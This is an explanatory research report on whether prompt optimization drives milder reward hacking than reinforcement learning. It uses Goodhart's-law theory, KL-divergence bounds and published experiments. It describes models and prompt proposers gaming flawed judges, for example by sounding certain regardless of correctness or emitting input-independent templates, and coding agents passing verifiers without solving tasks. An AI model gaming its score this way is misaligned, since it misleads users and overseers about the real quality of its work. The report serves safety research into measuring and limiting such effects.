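# How strongly prompt optimization drives reward hacking, compared with reinforcement learning

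## Two ways to optimize a language model against a score

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each of its attempts a numerical reward and making the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers can also improve a language model system without changing the weights, by rewriting the instructions, examples and notes in its prompt. A prompt optimizer automates this by proposing new prompts, scoring them and keeping the better ones. It usually uses a language model to write the prompts.

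Prompt optimization and reinforcement learning both try to raise a score that rarely measures exactly what people want. A prompt optimizer usually runs for a few rounds and compares a small pool of candidate prompts, while reinforcement learning can make thousands of small changes to the model's weights. Prompt optimization may therefore game its score more mildly, perhaps too mildly to reduce the real quality of the work. This is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as mild.

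Suppose a company runs a model that answers customers' factual questions. Checking every answer by hand costs too much, so a second model, the judge, grades each answer between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same reason for using such stand-ins, which is that the real objective is difficult or costly to measure. But this judge gives higher grades to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. The flaw is realistic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists authoritative tone among the surface features that win human approval and that optimization then exploits.

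The judge's grade is the proxy score, the number the optimizer raises. True quality is how well the system does the task. The company can only estimate it, from evidence the optimizer did not use, for example by having a specialist check a sample of answers against reference works. Specialists make mistakes too, and Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent check measures instead of treating it as infallible.

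### The two loops

Reinforcement learning starts with the model, a set of questions and the judge. The model writes several answers to each question, and the judge grades them. An answer together with its grade is called a rollout. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each grade with the average for the same question, then adjusts the weights to make the better-graded answers slightly more probable and the others slightly less. Suppose some answers happen to be worded more firmly than the rest and score above average. Firm wording then becomes slightly more likely, and after enough updates the model sounds certain about nearly everything, though no single step involves a decision to bluff. At the end, the company keeps the new weights.

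Developers usually add a brake. In the standard form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the proxy score of answer y to question x, π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference copy from before. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving.

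*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this kind of drift under three reinforcement learning algorithms. Under several reward designs, proxy scores rose disproportionately on samples that an independent check rejected. In one recurring pattern, the model produced the same high-scoring template regardless of the input.

Prompt optimization uses the same questions and the same judge, but it produces a new prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed. The starting prompt might be "Answer the customer's question." The task model answers a batch of questions under that prompt, and the judge grades the answers. A proposer model then receives the prompt, some of the answers, their grades and often written comments on what went wrong. Hedged answers lost marks, so the proposer adds the line "State your answer with certainty." The program tests the new prompt on a set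 of questions. The average grade rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so the program adds the prompt to a pool of candidates that later rounds can build on. If the line had lowered the grade, the program would have dropped it. GEPA, a prominent optimizer of this type, chooses which prompts to build on in a more elaborate way but follows a similar outline.

A customer might not be able to tell the two resulting systems apart.

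### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify whether the thing measured merely stops improving or gets worse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, allowed for both, writing that further optimization becomes "ineffective or harmful", but did not name the two outcomes separately. In a 2022 blog post, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein called the harmful outcome the strong version of Goodhart's law. He distinguished it from the familiar observation that whatever scores highest on a noisy measure tends to be worse than its score suggests, which explains why a gap opens between score and goal but not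 why performance on the goal would decline in absolute terms.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, named both halves. Over-optimizing is useless for the goal under the weak law and harmful to it under the strong one. Their formal test is the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring candidates, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong case. For an optimization run with measurements before and after, the practical equivalents are simple. In a weak Goodhart effect the proxy score rises more than true quality, and true quality does not fall. In a strong Goodhart effect true quality falls while the proxy score rises. Four invented outcomes for the company's system, all starting from 60% on both measures, show the difference:

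| Judge's score after the run | Correct answers after the run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | None: the gain is real |
| 80% | 65% | Weak: a quarter of the gain is real |
| 80% | 60% | Weak: none of the gain is real |
| 80% | 50% | Strong: the system has got worse |

Wahi reports a case like the third row in a production system, where a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate on one criterion rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

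Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues' formal definition requires the true objective to degrade, which would exclude it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, requires only high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility, which would include it. The broader definition is better for comparing severity, because the narrow one would count a method that only ever produced weak effects as free of reward hacking. The second row is harder to classify, because a partial gap can also come from luck on a small set of test questions, without any exploit.

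The distribution of the score's errors largely determines which effect appears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between M and G weakens only very slowly among candidates with higher and higher M. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are far more common, and the top of the ranking fills up with candidates that are there because of error. By their rule of thumb for thick tails, selecting more narrowly than the best 14% can backfire even when the score and goal have a correlation of 0.99. With bell-curve errors and the same correlation, their formula puts the threshold at about one candidate in 50 billion. A prompt optimizer that keeps the best of 20 prompts selects the top 5%, which would be harmless with bell-curve errors but too narrow with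 thick-tailed ones.

That calculation assumes that the errors have nothing to do with quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. Let goal and error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is then roughly

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Quality keeps rising with the threshold as long as a + c is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi guarantee that it is positive by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative when the errors are large and systematically favour worse answers, and quality then falls as the threshold rises, even with well-behaved tails. A judge that rewards confidence could make such errors on hard questions, where the best answer is often a tentative one.

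### How a score and quality come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, and the confident judge can illustrate all of them. In the first, regressional Goodhart, selecting for high grades also selects for noise, so the top-graded answers rank highly partly because they are good and partly because the judge overrated them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The mechanism affects every imperfect score, but in the simplest model the selected answers are still better than average, so the effect is weak on its own.

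Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces outputs for which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail on text that expresses certainty in every sentence. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies as extremal Goodhart 2,243 recorded runs in which coding agents passed the verifier without really solving the task.

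Causal Goodhart fits the example best. People who know an answer tend to give it confidently, so knowledge produces both the confidence and the correctness. An instruction to sound certain adds confidence but no knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same point about length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

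Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect it in their experiments because their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies. A modern proposer model told to raise a grade comes closer to being an adversarial agent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related "cobra effect", in which an incentive leads an agent to pursue a metric and the agent raises it in a way the incentive's designer had not considered.

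Wang and colleagues offer a different breakdown, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in which reward hacking results from three interacting forces. Objective compression reduces a complex goal to a single number, so a well-founded answer and a skilful bluff can receive the same grade. Optimization amplification pushes the system toward such blind spots in the evaluation, because high scores are easier to get there. In evaluator–policy co-adaptation, the model and evaluator adjust to each other over time, which can entrench the blind spots they share instead of removing them.

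Wang and colleagues apply the hypothesis mainly to training, and Wahi extends it to prompts. The division is useful because compression is the same for both of the company's methods, which use the same judge with the same flaw. If prompt optimization is milder, the reason must be mostly amplification, or how the company repairs its judge between rounds. Wahi points out that compression alone does no harm. For example, a judge whose grades were all 0.1 too high would still rank every answer correctly.

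### The case for mildness and the case against it

Prompt optimization may cause milder reward hacking than reinforcement learning, partly because it searches less. A reinforcement learning run can grade an enormous number of answers and use each one to adjust the weights, while a prompt run may try only a few dozen texts. It will probably miss an exploit that depends on some rare behaviour. Each prompt is also scored on its average over a batch of questions, so a trick that works on the judge once adds little. And because the weights stay fixed, the task model keeps the knowledge and habits it learned in training, and the prompt can only draw on behaviour the model is already capable of. Sohl-Dickstein lists limited capacity among the remedies for the strong effect, since a limited optimizer can't push the proxy past the point where it still resembles the goal. His toy example complicates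 this. Of three models fitted to the same ten data points, those with 4 and 10,000 parameters behaved sensibly between the points, and the one with 10 swung wildly. Finally, the optimized prompt is text, so a reviewer can read the line about certainty, question its purpose and delete it.

However, counting candidate prompts may badly understate the optimization pressure, because the language model proposing them can learn from graded answers. Reinforcement learning has to sample a confident answer before it can reinforce one, whereas a proposer that reads twenty graded answers can infer that the judge rewards confidence and write an instruction for it in one attempt. Many scorers also have flaws so obvious that finding them takes hardly any search. The instruction then affects every answer at once, including answers to questions nobody tested. Reviewing the prompt helps only if the reviewer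 recognizes the problem, and "State your answer with certainty" looks like ordinary style advice.

Wahi compares the two approaches in a small calculation with five possible outputs and no language model. A deliberately restricted method stands in for prompting, and a flexible one stands in for training. True quality starts at about 0.31. When the scorer's errors fall on rare outputs, the flexible method raises quality to about 0.67, but further optimization lowers it to 0.40, while the restricted method ends at 0.60. When the largest error falls on the most common output, the restricted method lowers quality to about 0.04 as its score rises to 0.87. Real prompts may not behave like the restricted method, but in this example the restriction protects against scorer errors on rare outputs and not against errors on common ones.

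In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) raise the more general worry that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. If so, running only a few rounds doesn't guarantee stopping in time. They also argue that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under strong optimization, but whether a prompt optimizer's search counts as strong is disputed.

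### Four senses of "milder"

People who disagree about mildness may have different quantities in mind. There are at least four:

- Less frequent. The exploit turns up in a smaller share of optimization runs, or in a smaller share of the answers within a run. These two rates can differ widely, because a prompt exploit that appears in one run out of fifty may affect every answer that the resulting system gives.
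- Less damaging to true quality. This is the distance between the third and fourth rows of the table, and measuring it takes an independent check. A large jump in the proxy score does not reveal it.
- Narrower in spread. The system sounds overconfident on the questions it was optimized for and behaves normally elsewhere, as opposed to carrying the habit into other tasks or developing related kinds of misbehaviour.
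- Easier to remove. Deleting a line and restoring last week's prompt takes minutes. Undoing a change in weights may take more training, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that misbehaviour which grew out of reward hacking can survive later safety training.

An exploit can be mild in one sense and severe in another. The certainty line is about as easy to remove as an exploit can be, but it affects every customer until someone removes it. It does very little damage if the model knows nearly all the answers, but a great deal if the model is often wrong and customers relied on its hedging to know when to check.

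## How optimization pressure is measured

Testing whether prompt optimization games its score more mildly because it searches less requires a measure of how strongly each method optimizes. Researchers usually compare outputs using KL divergence, the same measure that appears in the reinforcement learning penalty. Counting steps doesn't work because one weight update, one extra sampled answer and one rewritten prompt are not comparable units.

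For a given question x, this is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π,

where π₀ is the starting model and π is the optimized system. Researchers then average the result over questions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The KL is zero when the two systems give the same answers equally often, and large when the optimized system often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave.

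Suppose the company whose judge rewards confidence has a model that sounds certain in half its answers, and optimization makes it sound certain in all of them while changing nothing else. Each confident answer is now twice as likely as before, so the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If only 1% of the original answers had sounded certain, the KL would be log 100, or 4.6 nats. The calculation is the same whether new weights or a new prompt caused the change, which makes KL attractive for comparing reinforcement learning with prompt optimization.

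### The 2022 experiment

Much of the later work on measuring overoptimization builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking how quality rises and then falls during optimization requires reliable measurements at many points, and human labels cost too much for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. The optimizer had access only to a proxy, and the gold model provided an independent check.

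"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling on language models from the GPT-3 series. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for a single question fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

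With d as the square root of the KL, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of a and b, and b was smaller for larger proxy models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

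Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a value of b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Between the peak and the point where the gain reaches zero, the system is still better than at the start, but further optimization makes it worse.

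Best-of-n peaked and declined at a smaller KL than reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows roughly with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A best-of-n system can therefore be overoptimized at a KL where a reinforcement learning run is still improving, so a small KL doesn't by itself mean that hacking is mild.

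They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting either score, while a well-targeted change that adds little KL can alter behaviour substantially. An instruction to sound certain could easily be such a targeted change. In the first version of the company example, it added only 0.69 nats of KL but affected half of all answers.

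The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same rise in the gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. This suggests comparing methods at equal proxy scores, which is possible only if both optimize the same proxy.

The KL penalty stopped the model from drifting further, much as ending the run early would, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL. The authors suspected that this result depended on their training settings. They also used their formula to predict that retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times during the run would raise the gold score at distance d by b·d·log k and move the peak k times as far out. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same after each retraining.

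### Later measurements

The 2022 experiment is now mainly a historical reference point. It used small, old models on one family of tasks, and the paper warned that the formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate their evaluators. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the starting model. A prompt optimizer with a small pool might operate in that range.

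Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts on summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew, and runs with looser limits on KL often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in √KL, essentially the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The difference between the two formulas may therefore matter less than it first appeared.

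They also found that smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on answer length. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on the simplest features. If that also holds for prompts, a small budget could favour crude exploits instead of preventing them.

The 2022 study did not find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

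√min(log C, K).

The formula combines two limits on the gain. A system that has moved only K nats can't be very selective, so its gain is at most σ√(2K) when true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. C comparisons provide information about at most 2C answers, so the gain also can't exceed the gain from picking the best of them. Once the first limit exceeds the second, moving further brings no more improvement and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

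Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log C explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log C explained 99.0%, which hardly distinguishes the two. The evidence for the square root was clearer with larger proxies and noiseless labels. The researchers tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. They measured peak gold reward, but not how steeply quality falls after the peak. In the theory, the proxy that achieves the predicted gain equals the expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers expected quality.

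Still, the rule suggests that a safe amount of optimization depends on how much information went into the score. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about log(pC), where C is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in their model that are relevant to a given question. If p = 1%, the budget is log 6, or 1.8 nats, with 600 comparisons and 8.0 nats with 300,000. These figures are only rough illustrations because the theory applies to large numbers, but the first budget is smaller than the 2.05 nats that best-of-20 can reach.

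*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* measures a strong Goodhart effect in training. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. As a 2-billion-parameter model earned more of this reward, its quality fell by an average of 0.98 points on a ten-point scale from its level before reinforcement learning. An independent judge classified 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking. For a 32-billion-parameter model the rate was 18.3%, but 54.9% of responses were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

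When the researchers used a reward that also compared answers with reference answers, average quality rose at all four model sizes, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses got worse. The independent judge was a large model, which may have its own biases. The main results don't include KL, so they can't be placed on the 2022 curves. They do show that changing the reward can reverse the average effect on quality.

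### What a small pool can do

A prompt optimizer that keeps the best of 5 or 20 candidates resembles best-of-n with a small n, and for best-of-n the possible change can be calculated exactly. Suppose scores are continuous, so that there are no ties. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. The rank of a single random answer is uniform. The rank of the best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1), as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also use in their analysis. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which works out to

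log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is an upper bound for discrete outputs, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. It gives 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81 nats for a pool of 5 and 3.00 − 0.95 = 2.05 nats for a pool of 20. Under the 2022 best-of-n formula, a pool of 20 is beyond the peak if b is more than 0.35 times a, and a pool of 5 is beyond it if b is more than 0.56 times a.

These distances sound short, but they allow large changes in behaviour. Selection makes an answer more likely wherever n·u^(n−1) exceeds 1, which happens above the rank n^(−1/(n−1)). Adding up the increase over all those answers gives the largest possible change in the probability of any set of outputs:

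| Pool size | KL (nats) | Probability of the top-ranked set, before and after | Largest shift | √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 50.0% → 75.0% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 33.1% → 86.6% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 14.6% → 95.7% | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.5% → 99.0% | 0.95 | 1.34 |

The worst possible judge would score every wrong answer above every right one. With that judge, best-of-5 selection would reduce a model's accuracy from 67% to 13%, because the selected answer would be right only if all five were. Best-of-20 would reduce accuracy from 85% to about 4%. Real judges are much better than this, so the example shows only that selecting from a small pool can still greatly reduce accuracy.

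The last column of the table comes from a more general bound. Suppose the proxy's error, meaning the proxy score minus true quality, always lies within a range of width M. Wahi shows that optimization can then change the average gap between the proxy and true quality by at most

M · √(KL/2).

The bound holds because the average of a quantity with range M can change by at most M times the largest shift in probability, and Pinsker's inequality limits that shift to √(KL/2). The bound is 0.64M for a pool of 5 and 1.01M for a pool of 20. The second value is useless because the average can never change by more than M. The exact shifts in the table give tighter limits of 0.53M and 0.81M.

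Even for smaller pools, the bound may have little practical value. If both scores run from 0 to 1, the error can run from −1 to 1, so M can be as large as 2. If a system starts with no average gap, the gap can't exceed 1, but the bound is already above 1 at four candidates. The bound also limits only the gap, not the loss of quality. Wahi's counterexample shows that a method that can move further does not necessarily have the larger gap.

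### When more selection keeps helping

Khalaf and colleagues studied how true quality changes as n grows, and found that it depends on how quality varies with proxy rank at the bottom and top of the ranking. If a higher rank means better quality at both ends, true quality keeps improving with n. They call this monotonic improvement, and it is the only one of their four regimes in which true quality never falls. The judge from the previous section whose grades were all 0.1 too high belongs to this regime.

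In the regime called reward hacking, a higher rank means better quality among low-ranked answers but worse quality among high-ranked ones. As the number of candidates grows, selection first removes bad answers and then favours overrated ones, so quality rises and then declines. In the reverse case, called "reward grokking", quality falls at first and then recovers. If a higher rank means worse quality at both ends of the ranking, quality declines from the first extra candidate.

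These four patterns cover all cases in which true quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. Khalaf and colleagues claim that they cover every bounded measure of true quality, which is too strong. For example, if quality at rank u is 0.2 + u − 1.5u^10 + u^100, expected quality rises until n = 2, falls until about n = 40 and then rises again.

One of their invented examples is useful for judging small pools. True quality is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), where u is an answer's position in the ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so it rises through most of the ranking and collapses near the top. The expected quality of the top-ranked of n answers is then proportional to n / [(n + 12)(n + 13)]. It peaks at 12 or 13 candidates, is about 5% lower at 20, and falls to the level of a single random answer at 156. A pool of 20 therefore shows a strong Goodhart effect relative to a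 pool of 12 but still does much better than no selection, so whether someone calls the effect harmful depends on which of these two baselines they use.

They also ran a test on 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post, in which the proxy was wrong only about the highest-scoring summaries. When the flaw affected the top 5%, a softened form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. Small pools give some protection against flaws that affect rare outputs, because a pool of 5 has only a 23% chance of containing a summary from the top 5%, compared with 64% for a pool of 20.

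Their method for finding the best n needs a sample of true scores, for instance from a stronger and more expensive judge. The proxy score can't be used to find where the true score peaks, because the proxy keeps rising past that point.

### From answers to prompts

Best-of-n chooses a new answer for every question, whereas a prompt optimizer chooses one prompt for all of them. The same KL bound can apply to prompts under restrictive conditions. The following argument is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

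If a proposer model writes k prompts independently from a fixed distribution Q, without seeing any grades, and the program keeps the prompt that scores best, the selection is best-of-n applied to prompts instead of answers. The distribution of the chosen prompt therefore has a KL divergence of at most log k − (k − 1)/k nats from Q. The task model then answers using the chosen prompt, and how it answers doesn't depend on how the prompt was selected. By the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same random process can't increase the KL divergence between them. The same bound therefore applies to the distribution of answers, averaged over prompts, relative to the answers produced with a random prompt from Q. The limits are again 0.81 nats for 5 prompts and 2.05 nats for 20. Aouad and colleagues use a special case of this step in one of their proofs. The bound still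 holds if the grades are noisy, though part of the winning prompt's apparent gain may then be luck on the validation questions.

"On average" here means over many repetitions of the whole search, and the prompt chosen in one run can behave very differently from the average. The bound also measures distance from the proposer's typical prompt, not from the developer's seed prompt. If the proposer adds "State your answer with certainty" to every rewrite, the bound for a single candidate is zero, even though the system behaves quite differently than it did with the seed prompt.

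The bound is easier to interpret in terms of how often the proposer writes an exploit. Suppose a share q of its prompts contain one, and the judge always scores those prompts highest. The program then selects an exploit from k candidates with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 20 candidates, this probability is 2% if q is 0.1%, 18% if q is 1%, and 96% if q is 15%. A small blind search would therefore rarely find an unusual exploit but would almost always select a common one.

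The conditions fail once the proposer reads feedback, as it does in GEPA and similar optimizers. The second round's prompts then depend on the first round's grades and comments, so they no longer come from the fixed distribution Q. The bound still holds within the second round, but only relative to the distribution of prompts the proposer writes after reading the feedback. The number of candidates does not limit how far that distribution can be from Q.

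For example, suppose an unprompted proposer would write the certainty instruction once in 1,000 attempts, but writes it 90% of the time after seeing that hedged answers lost marks. That change alone is at least 5.9 nats, about the same as choosing the best of 1,000 blind proposals. It happens before the program has selected anything. A blind search would need about 2,300 candidates for a 90% chance of producing the instruction at least once.

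## How far a prompt can change a model's behaviour

A prompt optimizer can only select behaviour that some prompt can produce in the fixed model. More searching can't make the model exploit a flaw in the score if no prompt triggers that exploit, but even a tiny search can cause reward hacking if one ordinary sentence is enough to trigger it. A method's reach, the range of behaviour it can produce, is therefore separate from how efficiently it searches. Wahi makes this distinction in a September 2026 framework paper, which contains short proofs and worked examples but no new experiments on language models.

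In the useful sense, a behaviour is within a method's reach if the method can make it common. Possibility alone is too weak a test, because under ordinary sampling a language model already gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, whatever its training or prompt. But nobody is likely to see an exploit that a model would write once in a billion attempts.

### When one method's reach contains another's

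One argument that prompt optimization drives milder reward hacking than reinforcement learning is that training can change a model more than prompting can, so it can also go further wrong. Wahi's inclusion result gives a condition under which this argument holds. A system's gap is its average proxy score minus its average true quality. If method B can produce every system that method A can, then B's largest possible gap is at least as large as A's, because B can also produce the system with A's largest gap.

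Applying the result here requires showing that weight space contains prompt space, meaning that for every prompt, some setting of the weights gives the same answers without the prompt. This is plausible with unlimited training, since developers can train a model to imitate its own prompted answers. But real training runs have limits on computation, data and often KL divergence from the original model. In the earlier example, the instruction to sound certain moved the model by 0.69 nats, so a training run that must stay within 0.5 nats of the original model can't produce the same system. Wahi therefore wants researchers to establish inclusion for the particular comparison they are making.

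There is some evidence that a prompt can add things ordinary training runs miss. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated rounds of GEPA with rounds of reinforcement learning on 8-billion-parameter models. They fitted curves to each run's accuracy to estimate where it would level off. On all three tasks, the estimate was higher for the combined method than for reinforcement learning with a fixed generic prompt. For predicting the output of code, for example, it was 47.4% against 43.0%. The prompts may have extended what the system could do, or may only have helped training explore.

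Even where inclusion holds, it compares only worst cases. The method with the larger reach may never find its worst system.

When neither method can reach every behaviour the other can, the distance each moves the model also doesn't settle which can produce the larger gap between proxy score and true quality. Wahi shows this with three outputs that are equally likely at the start and all worthless, though the proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. Method A can leave the model alone or move it 0.280 nats, to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Method B can leave it alone or move it only 0.013 nats, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. A's move makes the overrated output less likely, so its largest gap is the 0.33 it started with, while B's is 0.40. True quality is zero throughout, so nothing gets worse in this example. It shows only that the method that moves the model about 20 times as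 far can have the smaller gap.

### The five-output example

Wahi's five-output calculation, mentioned in the opening section, shows how the location of a flaw matters. The table gives its inputs, and the last two columns show where the restricted method, which stands in for prompting, ends up under each proxy.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B | Feature f | Final probability, proxy A | Final probability, proxy B |
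|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 | 0.027 | 0.919 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.468 | 0.005 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.278 | under 0.001 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.108 | under 0.001 |

Output c is the best answer. Proxy A overrates d and e, which the model rarely produces. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of all answers. The average true quality starts at 0.3085.

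The restricted method adjusts a single parameter, t, choosing the value between −2 and 2 that gives the highest average proxy score. It multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(t·f) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising t favours outputs with a high f and lowering it does the reverse, so the method can't single out an output with an intermediate f.

Under proxy A, it turns the dial to 2. Output c, for example, gets 0.160 × e² = 1.182, and the five products sum to 2.526, so its new probability is 0.468. The average proxy score rises from 0.300 to 0.792, and true quality is now

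0.119 × 0.50 + 0.468 × 0.90 + 0.278 × 0.40 + 0.108 × 0.10 = 0.603.

That is almost twice the starting quality. Best-of-n selection reaches a slightly higher peak of 0.680 at 8 candidates. With more candidates, it picks d and e more often. Quality drops below its starting level at 87 candidates and ends at 0.100, when practically every selected answer is e.

The restricted method does well partly because the dial, t, is capped at 2. Its true quality peaks at about 0.61 when t is 1.75 and has started to decline by 2. If the cap were 4, the same formula would give a true quality of 0.40.

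Under proxy B, the method sets the dial to −2. The share of a rises from 50% to 92% and the proxy score rises from 0.751 to 0.870, while true quality falls from 0.3085 to about 0.042. This is a strong Goodhart effect, and it takes a move of only 0.44 nats, compared with 1.22 for the improvement under proxy A.

Selection also fails under proxy B, where true quality falls to 0.026 after only 5 candidates. The flexible method, which can reweight each output separately according to its score, lowers true quality less than the restricted one. At Wahi's strongest setting, the flexible method's true quality is 0.095 because it keeps some probability on c, which also has a high proxy score, whereas the dial can't favour a without suppressing c. This is consistent with the inclusion result. The flexible class contains every distribution over the five outputs, so its largest gap, 0.9, is at least as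 large as any other class's, but a method that maximizes the proxy score needn't reach that gap.

Wahi presents the dial as an illustration, not a model of real prompts. A real instruction doesn't shift answers along one fixed scale, and English has no equivalent of a cap of 2.

### Limits on text and limits on behaviour

Developers can limit the length of a prompt, the number of examples in it or the number of edits per round. Wahi distinguishes these limits on text from limits on behaviour, which restrict how much the model's answers may change. The KL bounds need a limit on behaviour, which a KL penalty in training provides directly but an edit limit doesn't.

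A cap on length makes the number of possible prompts finite but still enormous. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^517 prompts of 100 tokens. Edit limits can also allow large changes, because one edit can replace a whole block of text and many small edits can add up over successive rounds. Even a short rule can encode an identifying detail of a test case. Wahi still considers text limits useful because they make changes easier to review, but recommends tracking the cumulative change and measuring behaviour on a separate set of questions.

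The same kind of edit can also have different effects on different tasks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, a 2026 analysis of about 20,000 records from real prompt optimization runs, found that the link between a type of edit and performance differed consistently between groups of tasks. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) found that even meaningless padding of the same length as an optimized prompt changed the model's internal states and made its performance worse.

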